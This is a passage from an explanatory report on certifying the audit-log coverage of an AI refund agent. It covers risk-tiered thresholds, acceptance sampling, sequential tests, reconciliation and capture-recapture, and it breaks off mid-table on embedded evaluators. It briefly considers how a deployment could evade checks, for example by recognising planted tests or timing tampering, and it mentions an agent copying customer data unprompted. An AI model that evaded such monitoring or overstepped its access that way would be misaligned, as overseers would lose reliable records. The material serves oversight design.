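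Outages are a better reason to allow coverage below 100%. If the shop's log failed for as long as Cloudflare's did and the agent stopped, coverage would stay at 100%, but the agent would leave about 4,900 actions undone, or nearly a thousand conversations. Most of those customers could wait until the afternoon, but people who need an ambulance could not wait that long for an agent to dispatch one.

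Stopping can be partial. Google thinks it right to take a contacts service down entirely if a fault shows one user's private contacts to another, but not if profile pictures fail to load. The shop could likewise block payments but allow order lookups. It could also save records locally and send them later. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, lost the connection to its audit-log store for 28 minutes on 1 April 2026. Some events arrived up to 29 minutes late, but none were lost.

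A system that fails closed can still lose records because it stops only for faults that it detects. OpenAI's service dropped audit events for about three months because a separate fault had disrupted the alerts. Safeguards can also make a failure worse. A Cloudflare failsafe sent logs for all customers if the list of customers went missing. When an engineering mistake left the list blank for less than five minutes, the failsafe created about forty times the usual number of storage buffers and overloaded the system for hours. Cloudflare admitted that it had not regularly tested for this.

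A crash midway through a payment is harder to prevent by design. If the gateway logs that it is about to pay £60, sends the payment and crashes before logging the result, the log doesn't show whether the money went out. The shop may be able to find out from the processor, but the original record is incomplete.

The shop should therefore design for 100% coverage, but the certifier should set the pass mark lower. The shop should build its payment tool to refuse any payment it can't record, and should investigate each gap as a defect, including gaps that the threshold allows. A thief could then no longer count on the shop ignoring a missing record. The certifier measures what happened, with some error, so if the pass mark were 100%, a sound deployment could fail because of one crash or one misjudged record. The shop would also have a strong reason to hide the gap.

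### Thresholds for the refund agent

A certifier could divide the refund agent's million actions into three groups by splitting the 990,000 low-risk ones according to whether they reach a customer or involve personal data.

| Group | Actions a month | Minimum recorded | Missing records allowed | If the log is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and changes to payment details | 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | Block the action |
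| Messages to customers and access to personal data | 290,000 | 99.9% | 290 | Save locally and send later |
| Everything else, such as order-status checks | 700,000 | 99.5% | 3,500 | Save locally and send later |

These minimums come from the harm formula, with guesses for *h*. If half of the unrecorded payments are harmful, one missing record a month means an average of 0.5 unexplained harmful payments a month. If one in 500 unrecorded actions in the middle group is harmful, the 290 missing records add about 0.6 a month. If one in 10,000 is harmful in the last group, that adds 0.35. The total is between one and two unexplained harmful actions a month, which the insurer may or may not accept. If the shop could show that only a tenth of its unrecorded payments are harmful, 99.95% coverage would be enough for the first group.

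A deployment exactly at these minimums would have overall coverage of about 99.6%, so it would fail a single threshold of 99.9%. But it could lose at most one payment record, while a deployment that passed the single threshold could lose 1,000.

The minimums also work reasonably well for investigations. Suppose a fraud consists of five payments or changes to payment details, 15 actions from the middle group and 30 from the last. If gaps are independent, there is a 98% chance that all 20 actions in the first two groups have records, and an 85% chance that all 50 do. Raising the last group's minimum to 99.9% would increase the chance of a complete record to about 96%, which may be worth doing if the extra lookup records are cheap.

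To deal with clusters of missing records, the certifier should also limit any gap in the records to five minutes. If the local copies failed too, a twenty-minute outage would lose about 130 records in the middle group and 320 in the last. Both losses are well within the monthly allowances, but nobody could reconstruct what the agent did in those twenty minutes.

The only minimum for reviewed coverage would be 100% of refunds above £200, which the shop's policy already requires a manager to approve. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that is surely right for order lookups.

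Allowing only one missing payment record a month is strict, since two unlucky crashes would make the shop fail. The certifier could instead allow three missing payment records over three months. A longer period normally makes it easier to hide an outage, but that matters less here because the shop blocks payments whenever it knows the log is down.

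## How can a sample show that the threshold is met?

Software could run some of the tests for an audit-grade record on all of June's million actions, but other tests need a person. If tracing one action through every system takes ten minutes, tracing a million would take about 167,000 hours, while tracing a sample of 299 would take about 50. Buyers of manufactured parts have long had the same problem and deal with it through acceptance sampling. They check a random sample, count the defects and accept or reject the whole batch based on that count.

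For the refund agent, the batch is the month's in-scope actions and a defect is a nonconforming action. The certifier has to draw the sample from a complete list of actions, since a sample from the log can't include actions that weren't logged.

### Two numbers and two risks

The simplest plan has a sample size, *n*, and an acceptance number, *c*. The certifier draws *n* actions at random, looks for their records, and passes the deployment if at most *c* of the records are missing or inadequate.

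Chance can lead the certifier to reject a good batch or accept a bad one. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, describes these two risks using two defect rates. The lower rate is the acceptance quality limit (AQL), at which the producer expects a batch to pass. The producer's risk is the chance that a batch at the AQL fails. The higher rate is the rejectable quality level (RQL), which NIST calls the lot tolerance percent defective. The consumer's risk is the chance that a batch at the RQL passes. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the producer's risk is customarily set at 5% and the consumer's at 10%. The calculations below use a consumer's risk of 5%, usually called 95% confidence.

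If a share *p* of all actions is nonconforming, and the batch is much larger than the sample, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ [*n*! ÷ (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *c*

Each term is the chance of finding exactly *i* bad records. A graph of P(pass) against *p* is the plan's operating characteristic curve, from which each side can read its risk of a wrong decision. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the threshold and then drop straight to zero, but achieving that requires checking every record.

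Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. In the Second World War the American military applied the method to bullets, which are destroyed by testing. The military's tables became MIL-STD-105, whose last version is the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The military dropped it in 1995, but civilian standards based on it are still in use, including ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). These methods may also suit an agent's log, since the 1989 standard lists "data or records" among the things it can apply to. Its plans go down to an AQL of 0.01%, which corresponds to 99.99% coverage.

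### Samples with no failures allowed

If *c* is zero, only the first term of the sum remains, and the chance of passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier wants this to be no more than the consumer's risk, β, when *p* is at the RQL:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln β. Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln β ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With β at 5%, the required samples are as follows.

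| Coverage to demonstrate | Rate to rule out | Records to check, all good | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

*n* is roughly three divided by the rate, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Each extra nine in the threshold requires a sample ten times larger.

The number of records needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. To rule out a rate of 1% in a batch of 10,000 actions, a certifier needs 294 records, compared with 299 for a very large batch. A small company would therefore pay almost as much for its certificate as a large one. Checking quarterly instead of monthly would cut the certifier's work by about two-thirds, but it would also make an outage easier to hide.

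The zero-failure plan is simple, but it can fail good deployments. Suppose the certifier uses the 299-record plan and the shop's true nonconforming rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% rate the certifier wants to rule out. The chance of drawing no bad record is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so the shop fails 26% of the time. The certifier can reduce this risk by allowing one or two bad records and checking more records to compensate. The table gives the chance of passing under three plans, each of which passes a deployment with a 1% nonconforming rate about 5% of the time.

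| True nonconforming rate | 299 records, none bad | 473 records, at most one bad | 628 records, at most two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With 473 records and one failure allowed, the shop at 0.1% fails the test about 8% of the time. The extra 174 records take about 29 hours to check, which is probably a smaller burden than wrongly refusing a certificate to one good shop in four. Mediocre deployments, such as one at 0.5%, also pass more often under the larger plans, although the promise to the insurer doesn't cover those deployments.

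The American military nevertheless moved towards zero-failure plans. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, issued in 1996, a batch is acceptable only if the sample contains no nonconforming unit. The reasoning, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, is that a buyer committed to continuous improvement shouldn't agree on a tolerable number of defects in advance. That is a reasonable position on how suppliers should behave, but it doesn't make a clean sample stronger evidence. A shop that passes with 299 clean records and one that passes with 628 records and two failures have both ruled out a 1% failure rate at the same confidence.

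"95% confidence" means that a deployment at the RQL would pass 5% of the time, not that 95% of certified deployments are good. Suppose 100 shops with a nonconforming rate of 1% and ten with a rate of 0.1% apply under the 299-record plan. On average, five of the bad shops and about seven of the good ones pass, so about 40% of the certificates go to bad shops. An insurer should therefore ask how many shops applied and failed.

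### Is the threshold the AQL or the RQL?

A threshold of 99.9% could mean either that deployments with 99.9% coverage nearly always pass or that deployments with less nearly always fail, but no sample of a practical size can ensure both.

If the certifier treats 0.1% as the AQL, it can look up a plan in the military tables. For a batch of more than 500,000, the usual plan samples 1,250 records and allows three failures. A shop with exactly 99.9% coverage passes 96% of the time. But a shop with 99.7% coverage passes about half the time, and one with 99.5% passes 13% of the time, so an insurer who read the certificate as "at least 99.9%" would often be wrong.

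If the certifier treats 0.1% as the RQL, the certificate supports that reading, but the shop needs to do much better than the threshold to pass. With 2,995 records and no failures allowed, a shop at 99.95% fails 78% of the time, even though it is missing only half as many records as the threshold permits. It would need 99.99% coverage and a plan that samples 4,742 records and allows one failure to pass about nine times in ten.

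The amount of checking depends mostly on how close together the two rates are. To distinguish 99.95% from 99.9%, with both risks at 5%, the certifier has to check about 31,400 records and allow up to 22 failures. At ten minutes a record, that takes more than 5,000 hours.

A certificate's threshold seems better read as the RQL, because people relying on the certificate will assume that the threshold is a minimum. The scheme should then also publish its AQL, so that companies know what to aim for. The Department of Defense warned in its standard that choosing an AQL gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit, and that warning applies here too.

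A pass also doesn't measure a deployment's coverage. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A shop that passes with 2,995 clean records can say that a deployment with 99.9% coverage would have had only a 5% chance of doing as well, but it can't advertise 100% coverage.

### A separate sample for each risk group

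A sample drawn from the whole month can miss a fault concentrated in high-risk actions, just as a coverage figure for the whole month can. When the payment tool's fault destroyed half of the high-risk records, the overall nonconforming rate was only 0.5%, so the shop had a 22% chance of passing the 299-record plan. A sample of just five high-risk actions would have had a 97% chance of catching the fault.

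Statisticians deal with this by stratifying, or dividing the batch into groups and sampling each one. The Department of Defense's version samples each group in proportion to its size. That makes the sample representative, but it doesn't help much with rare and dangerous actions. High-risk actions are 1% of the refund agent's total, so a proportional sample of 2,995 would contain about 30 of them. If records were missing for 5% of high-risk actions, all 30 sampled actions would still have records 21% of the time. The certifier should give each group its own sampling plan, with a sample large enough to test that group's minimum.

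Under the three minimums proposed earlier, a zero-failure plan requires 598 records for the 700,000 low-risk actions (minimum 99.5%) and 2,995 for the 290,000 customer messages and uses of personal data (minimum 99.9%). For the 10,000 payments and changes to payment details (minimum 99.99%), the formula gives 29,956, about three times as many records as exist.

The formula is inaccurate here because it assumes an infinitely large batch. By an exact calculation, the certifier would need to check 7,764 records in a batch of 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two missing records. It might as well check all 10,000, mostly by software, and have people trace the ones that fail. Sampling is a good way to check the agent's routine work, but it does little for payments when the minimum is this strict.

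Using two zero-failure plans together also fails good shops too often. A shop whose nonconforming rate is a tenth of the limit in both sampled groups passes both plans only 55% of the time. Allowing two failures in each plan raises that to about 95%, but requires about 6,300 records for one group and 1,260 for the other. Checking them all would take about 1,260 hours, or nearly eight people working for a month.

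### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed sample wastes effort when the first few records are enough to decide. One remedy is to sample in two stages. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector first checks 88 items from a batch of 1,000, accepting the batch if at most one is defective and rejecting it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most four defects in total. The risks of accepting a bad batch and rejecting a good one are close to those of a single sample of 134, and the average number of items checked is always lower.

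Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took the idea to its limit by deciding after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. The test keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses. For the refund agent, these could be that the nonconforming rate is 0.1% or that it is 1%. Every record changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 1% than at 0.1%:

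- A bad record is ten times likelier at 1%, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303.
- A good record is slightly less likely at 1%, so it adds ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999), or −0.00905.

The certifier passes the deployment when the score falls to ln[β ÷ (1 − α)] and fails it when the score rises to ln[(1 − β) ÷ α], where α is the producer's risk. With both risks at 5%, the limits are −2.944 and +2.944.

Suppose the first 211 records are good and the 212th is bad. The score falls to −1.910 and then jumps to +0.393. With no bad records, the shop would have passed at record 326. Now it needs 369 more good records in a row to pass, which would take it to record 581. If a second bad record turns up at record 300, the shop can't pass until record 837. But if two bad records had turned up within the first 185, the shop would have failed at the second one.

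With these limits, a deployment at 0.1% fails between 2% and 3% of the time and one at 1% passes about 5% of the time. These error rates nearly match those of the fixed plan of 628 records, but the test checks only about 415 records on average in the first case and 250 in the second. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

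The savings are smaller when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, because the score can take a long time to lead to a decision. Vasanthamani's lecture notes, *Statistical Quality Control*, point out that inspection could in principle continue indefinitely, so inspectors usually stop after a reasonable number of items. The certifier should fix in advance both that number and how to decide if sampling reaches it. Otherwise, a certifier under pressure from its customer could keep sampling until a run of good records produced a pass.

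### Sampling a stream

Agents act continuously rather than in batches. Monthly certificates are convenient, but if the log starts failing on 3 June, a certifier who samples in July will find out four weeks late. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for a similar problem in factories, where products came off a conveyor belt one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works. The inspector checks every unit until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction *f*. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

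The share of units checked in the long run is

*F* = *f* ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ]

Suppose the certifier applies this to the refund agent's 290,000 customer messages and uses of personal data, with *i* at 500 and *f* at one in 100. If 0.1% of the records are bad, it checks 1.6% of all records, or about 4,800 a month. If 0.5% are bad, it checks 11%, and if 1% are bad, it checks 61%, or roughly 176,000 records. The certifier checks more records when more of them are bad, but only software could keep up with the increase.

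Dodge's plan also limits the average defect rate of what leaves the factory, to about 0.5% in this example, because the inspector replaces every defective unit he finds with a good one. A shop usually can't recreate the missing record of an address lookup, so the certifier gets an early warning but no such limit.

The ceiling also assumes that defects arrive at a steady rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that there is still a ceiling without that assumption, but it can be much higher. For example, an employee who knows when the certifier is checking everything could tamper with the log only at other times. If the certifier then checks one random record in every 100, the employee can spoil 100 records before the certifier finds one of them and returns to checking everything. After 500 good records pass, the cycle repeats. As a result, 99 of every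 600 records, or 16.5%, are bad and unrepaired. The certifier should therefore keep the shop from knowing when it is checking everything, which is easier if the certifier works from its own copy of the records.

### Tightening and relaxing inspection

A supplier with a long good record needs less checking than one that failed last month. The Department of Defense's 1989 standard turns this into fixed rules for moving between three levels of inspection:

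| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass, with few defects in the samples and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting on samples | Five batches in total fail under tightened inspection |

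In one example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, normal inspection takes 125 items and allows five defects. Tightened inspection takes the same number but allows three defects, and reduced inspection takes 50 items and allows two. Under the new edition of the ISO standard, a producer with consistently good quality can also qualify to skip inspection of randomly chosen batches.

Switching between normal and tightened inspection makes small samples more powerful. Another example in the textbook takes 50 items from each batch under normal inspection and 80 under tightened. Over a long series of batches, its operating characteristic curve is close to that of a single plan that takes 233 items from every batch. But the improvement applies to the series as a whole, so an insurer can learn little from it about any one month. A deployment's first certificate is based on an isolated batch, for which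 the Department of Defense recommends choosing the plan by its RQL and consumer's risk.

The rules also work slowly if each batch covers a month. A shop whose batches all failed would spend two months on normal inspection and five on tightened before the certifier had to stop. Daily batches would shorten this to a week, but because the sample size hardly depends on the size of the batch, about thirty times as many items would need checking. Weekly batches might be a sensible compromise, with software doing most of the checks.

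### Gaps that come in clusters

These calculations all assume that each record in the sample is drawn independently. An auditor might prefer to open a few sessions and check every record in them, since most of the work is understanding the case. But if one record in a session is missing, its neighbours are more likely to be missing too, so each extra record from the same session provides less new information.

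Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of actions checked in each session, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is zero if the gaps are independent and one if each session's records are either all good or all bad. For long sessions of 50 actions and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The sample of 299 becomes about 3,230 records from 65 sessions, and the sample of 2,995 becomes about 32,300. The refund agent's sessions average only five actions, so its design effect would be 1.8 at the same ρ.

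The formula is only approximate for rare gaps, because two patterns with the same ρ can need different samples. Even so, a sample of whole sessions can be much too small. Suppose one session in 21 loses about a fifth of its records and the others lose none, so that 1% of all records are missing and ρ is about 0.2. A certifier who checked six whole sessions would have 300 records, which looks like enough. But there is a 75% chance that all six sessions would have no missing records, and the plan is supposed to allow only a 5% chance.

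The auditor can solve this by drawing single actions at random from the whole month. The auditor may still need to read the rest of a session to judge the chosen action, but only that action counts towards the sample. The sample then gives the right risks of error for the month's total, however clustered the gaps are. It can still miss a short outage, so the auditor needs to check any limit on the longest gap separately.

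### Checkers who make mistakes

If checkers wrongly fail a share *a* of good records and wrongly pass a share *b* of bad ones, the certifier in effect samples from a different nonconforming rate:

apparent rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

When bad records are rare, wrongly failing good records distorts the result far more than wrongly passing bad ones. If every record is good but checkers wrongly fail one in 100, a sample of 299 records has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, which is enough to fail the deployment. If checkers instead wrongly pass 20% of bad records, a deployment in which 1% of records are bad passes 9% of the time, up from 5% with perfect checking. Increasing the sample to 373 records brings that risk back to 5%.

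Some checks are much less reliable than that. When Dai and colleagues asked panels to find altered records, the panels flagged 10% of the clean ones. The tampering they were looking for was subtle, and so harder to notice than a missing card number, but no deployment could realistically pass a zero-failure plan with that rate of false alarms.

A second person should therefore recheck every record that fails. If the second check is independent and also wrongly fails one good record in 100, only one good record in 10,000 fails both checks, and a perfect deployment fails the 299-record plan about 3% of the time. With 2,995 records it would still fail 26% of the time. The second person should not work for the shop or know whether it would lose its certificate after one more failure. To measure wrong passes, the certifier can mix in records it has deliberately spoiled.

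### Choosing the batch and trying again

Under the Department of Defense's standard, the contractor identifies the batches. This works well enough for bolts, but a shop that chooses its own certification period can pick its best month, or a period that includes enough good records to offset a fault. Suppose the shop changes its logging software on 21 June and the new version loses 1.5% of records. The rate for June as a whole is 0.5%, so the 299-record plan gives the shop a 22% chance of passing, compared with 1% if the sample came only from the last ten days.

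The standards contain a partial answer. The Department of Defense says that a batch should consist of units made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time, and ISO requires a separate series for each production process. So when a shop installs a new logging system, a certifier could treat it as a new process and start a new batch. The certifier should also set the period's dates before it begins, and choose the sample only after the shop has handed over a final checkpoint of its log. If staff knew which 299 actions the certifier would check, they could make sure those records were perfect.

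Repeated attempts undermine a plan even when every sample is honest. A deployment at 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing the 299-record plan on a single attempt. If it may try three times with fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once is 53%, and with five attempts it is 72%, even if its records don't improve. A shop could also get extra attempts by going to several certifiers and mentioning only the one that passed it.

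The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-642E*, a product specification, lets a contractor repair a rejected batch and submit it again, but the batch then gets tightened inspection and the contractor must disclose the earlier rejection. Resubmitted batches don't count towards a change of inspection level under the 1989 standard, so a supplier can't return to normal inspection by passing on second attempts.

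A certifier of agents could adopt the disclosure rule almost unchanged. If the shop disputes a result for June, any new sample should be added to the old one and judged by a plan that both sides agreed on in advance, because the records missing from June will still be missing. July is a new batch, so if the shop has fixed its log by then, its July result should not depend on the June sample.

### How financial auditors sample controls

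Financial auditors use the same mathematics to test a company's internal controls, such as the rule that a manager must approve any refund above £200. The auditor samples refunds above that amount, checks each for approval and counts the deviations. Auditors often tolerate a deviation rate of several percent, so their samples are small. By the zero-failure formula, 59 clean items are enough to rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

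Some auditors also sample sequentially. AccountingTools' *Sequential sampling definition* describes an auditor who draws the sample in two to four groups, stopping once the evidence is sufficient and continuing if deviations turn up. According to the same source, the method works best when auditors expect few deviations, which should be true of any agent with a chance of certification.

A certifier can't copy the auditors' sample sizes, though, because a 5% limit, whether taken from auditing or from share trading, is far too loose for the refund agent. Financial auditors can accept that limit because they also test the accounts directly, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance. If the approvals turn out to be patchy, they can do more direct testing and still reach an opinion on the accounts.

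## How can a certifier count actions that left no record?

A certifier has to look outside the agent's log to count unrecorded actions, just as a financial auditor looks outside a company's books by asking the bank to confirm a balance. Suppose the refund agent took a million actions in June, and its log contains 980,000 perfect records and nothing about the other 20,000 actions. A certifier who samples 2,995 entries from the log will find no bad records. That result would look like good evidence of 99.9% coverage when the true figure is 98%, and a larger sample from the same log would make the wrong figure look even better supported.

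Tamper protection doesn't reveal unrecorded actions, because an action that never produced a record breaks no link in a hash chain. Racioppi writes that an auditor with Mandato's log, its checkpoints and the public verification material can check completeness without trusting the operator. That holds only if every call went through the proxy and nobody suppressed a record before the next checkpoint. Racioppi admits that an operator could suppress records this way, and suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or a co-signer.

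A certifier can detect some missing records if the payment tool numbers each refund before it tries to write the record. A jump from 5,001 to 5,003 then shows that a record is missing. But a refund that someone pays through another tool never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

The certifier can compare the log with records that other organisations keep, carry out actions of its own and look for them in the log, or estimate the number of missing actions from the overlap between two incomplete logs.

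### Reconciliation with outside records

To reconcile the two sets of records, the certifier takes each refund on the card processor's statement and looks for it in the agent's log. This exposes refunds that are missing from the log, which are the ones that matter for coverage. Checking the log's refunds against the statement would instead expose refunds that the shop had made up.

The certifier has to match individual refunds, because the statement and the log can show the same total even when the log is incomplete. Both could show 8,000 refunds, for example, if the log missed 60 and retries made it record 60 others twice. Matching requires an identifier that appears in both places, such as the processor's transaction number. The certifier also has to allow for refunds that the agent paid late on 30 June and the processor dated 1 July. If employees pay refunds with the agent's login, the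 statement can't show who paid which, so the agent needs its own login.

The processor should send its statement straight to the certifier. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for more than three years not asked a Singapore bank directly about money the company claimed to hold there, and had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

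| Outside record | Who controls it | What it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card processor's statement | The processor | Unrecorded refunds | Has nothing on lookups or messages |
| Email provider's delivery log | The provider | Unrecorded messages | Has nothing on what the agent read first |
| Cloud provider's log | The provider, but the shop chooses the settings | Unrecorded calls to databases and storage | May leave out reads of data |
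| Network gateway's log | Usually the shop | Connections to unexpected services | Several actions can share one connection |
| Model supplier's bill | The supplier | Model use missing from the log | Doesn't identify actions |

Whether an action leaves a record can depend on the logging settings. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, doesn't log reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns that on. The crudest check is to compare the log with the supplier's bill. If the supplier charges for 1,250,000 requests and the shop's log contains 1,245,000, some records may be missing, but failed requests and retries could easily explain a difference of 0.4%.

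For payments, a certifier can get an exact count by reconciling the log with the statement. If the log has adequate records for 7,996 of the 8,000 refunds on the statement, coverage of refunds is 99.95%. Lookups in the shop's own database may have no outside record. Racioppi plans to test Mandato by counting the calls that reach the tools and looking for each one in the proxy's log. A certifier could do the same for lookups, but it would have to watch the count being made, since the shop usually runs both the tools and the log.

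### Planted test actions

A certifier can also trigger actions itself, so that it knows they happened. It opens ordinary-looking accounts, buys things, asks for refunds and changes its delivery address, keeping a private list of what it did and when. It can give the insurer a hash of the list beforehand, to prove later that it didn't invent the list. At the end of the month it asks the shop for the matching records.

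This method works for some lookups, because an agent that correctly tells a customer when her parcel will arrive must have looked up the order. By the zero-failure formula, the certifier needs about 3,000 planted actions to support a threshold of 99.9%. Actions in the same conversation tend to lose their records together, so the certifier should count only one from each conversation. Running 3,000 conversations is manageable, because they make up 1.5% of the shop's monthly traffic and software could play most of the customers. A threshold of 99.99% would need about 30,000 conversations, which is too many to hide and would noticeably change the traffic being certified.

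Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a similar method for software in the early 1970s. He suggested planting known errors in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real errors they had missed. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Planted refunds have the same weakness, because a simple request for £20 is unlikely to trigger the crash that loses a record. The certifier should therefore include awkward cases, such as an order with 40 items, a customer who cancels halfway through a refund, and requests at the shop's busiest hour.

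The shop might also recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. A shop could take special care over the certifier's accounts, so the certifier should vary the names and cards it uses and hide the test dates from the staff who run the log. Even a well-hidden test covers only actions that customers can trigger, so it would miss an employee who pays himself refunds through a back-office tool, or an agent that starts copying customer data unprompted.

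### Estimating from two incomplete logs

Capture-recapture comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches more and sees what share are marked. If one in ten is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

For the refund agent, suppose that over three days the agent's log contains 98,000 actions. A network gateway, which keeps only about half of what passes through it to save space, has a log of 50,000. The certifier matches the two and finds 49,000 actions in both. The estimated total is

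*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 98,000 × 50,000 ÷ 49,000 = 100,000

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two logs and *m* is the number of matches. The reasoning is that the agent's log contains 98% of the actions in the gateway's log, so it presumably contains 98% of all actions.

| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Not in the agent's log | 1,000 | About 1,000 (estimated) |

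The two logs together contain 99,000 different actions, so about 1,000 are in neither. Chance adds little uncertainty with logs this large. The usual variance formula gives a 95% range of about 90 either side of the estimated total.

Estimated coverage is *n*₁ ÷ *N*, which simplifies to *m* ÷ *n*₂ because the size of the agent's log cancels out. The certifier is in effect treating the gateway's log as a sample of everything the agent did, so the estimate is only as reliable as that sample.

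Part of the result doesn't depend on the sample. The gateway has shown that at least 1,000 actions are missing from the agent's log, out of at least 99,000. Coverage therefore can't be above 99.0%, and a certifier could fail this deployment against a 99.9% threshold without estimating anything, though passing a deployment requires more trust in the method.

### When both logs miss the same actions

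The formula assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an action missing from the agent's log is as likely as any other to appear in the gateway's. Often it is less likely, because a server crash may interrupt both logs or someone may delete entries from both. The certifier then finds too many matches among the recorded actions, so it underestimates the total and overestimates coverage.

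The size of the error depends on the odds ratio, θ. This is the odds that an action in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's, divided by the same odds for an action that isn't in the agent's log. The number of actions in neither log is

θ × (agent's log only) × (gateway's log only) ÷ (both)

| θ | Actions in neither log | Total actions | Agent log's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 99,500 | 98.5% |
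| 1 (independent) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 104,000 | 94.2% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 119,000 | 82.4% |

Every row fits the same 98,000, 50,000 and 49,000, so the certifier can't learn θ from the two logs and has to find out how they work. θ can also be below 1. If the gateway writes mostly when the main log is down, the logs will have few matches and the certifier will greatly overestimate how many actions are missing.

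Logs can also be dependent because they cover different kinds of action. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 actions are lookups, and the agent's log contains 99% of them and the gateway's log 50%. The other 1,000 are payments through a faulty tool, and the logs contain only 10% and 5% of them. The logs fail independently within each group, but the pooled formula gives a total of about 99,190. The certifier would conclude that the agent's log is missing about 1,080 actions, when it is missing 1,890.

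Chandra Sekar and Deming dealt with this problem in 1949, when they compared official registers of births and deaths near Calcutta with lists from a house-to-house survey. They recommended dividing the population into groups with similar members and estimating each group separately. For the faulty payments, this gives 100 × 50 ÷ 5, or 1,000, which is correct, although a real estimate from only five matches would be very uncertain.

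Grouping works only if the certifier knows which differences matter. The US Census Bureau uses much the same formula to check its census against a follow-up survey. After the 2000 census, it concluded that the census and the survey had both tended to miss some of the same men. It corrected for this using the expected ratio of men to women, which came from records of births, deaths and migration. A certifier could similarly use the card processor's statement to check whether the estimate for payments is believable.

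A third log helps somewhat. Fienberg showed in 1972 how to use three or more lists to allow for dependence between pairs, though the method still needs an assumption about how all the lists interact. Link showed in 2003 that when some animals are harder to catch than others, models that fit the data equally well can give very different totals. Adding logs also can't reveal actions that had no chance of appearing in any of them, such as those of a forgotten script with its own login.

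Matching errors have the opposite effect. If clocks that disagree by a few seconds cause the certifier to miss 1% of the true matches, *m* falls from 49,000 to 48,510 and estimated coverage falls from 98% to 97%. For a deployment that must reach 99.9% coverage, an error of that size is about ten times the allowed shortfall.

Capture-recapture is therefore most trustworthy when the certifier designs one record to be independent of the other. The certifier could place its own recorder at a point that every lookup must pass, such as the customer database, and set it to keep a random 5% of the requests. The agent's log could then have no effect on which requests the recorder kept, provided that the shop couldn't interfere with the recorder.

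For the refund agent, a sensible certifier would check the agent's log of payments against the processor's records and its log of messages against the email provider's. For lookups, it would use a random recorder and planted actions. It could also merge all the actions it finds into one list, which would be better to sample from than the agent's log.

### What the certifier has to see

To count unrecorded actions, the certifier needs its own read-only login at the card processor, the gateway's settings, and a list of every login that can spend the shop's money or read its customers' data. It also needs to talk to the engineers, because one of them may already know about a night-time script that bypasses the gateway, while an outsider could search for weeks without finding it.

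AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that testing a finished model can't be enough, because the risk also depends on factors such as whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

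OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
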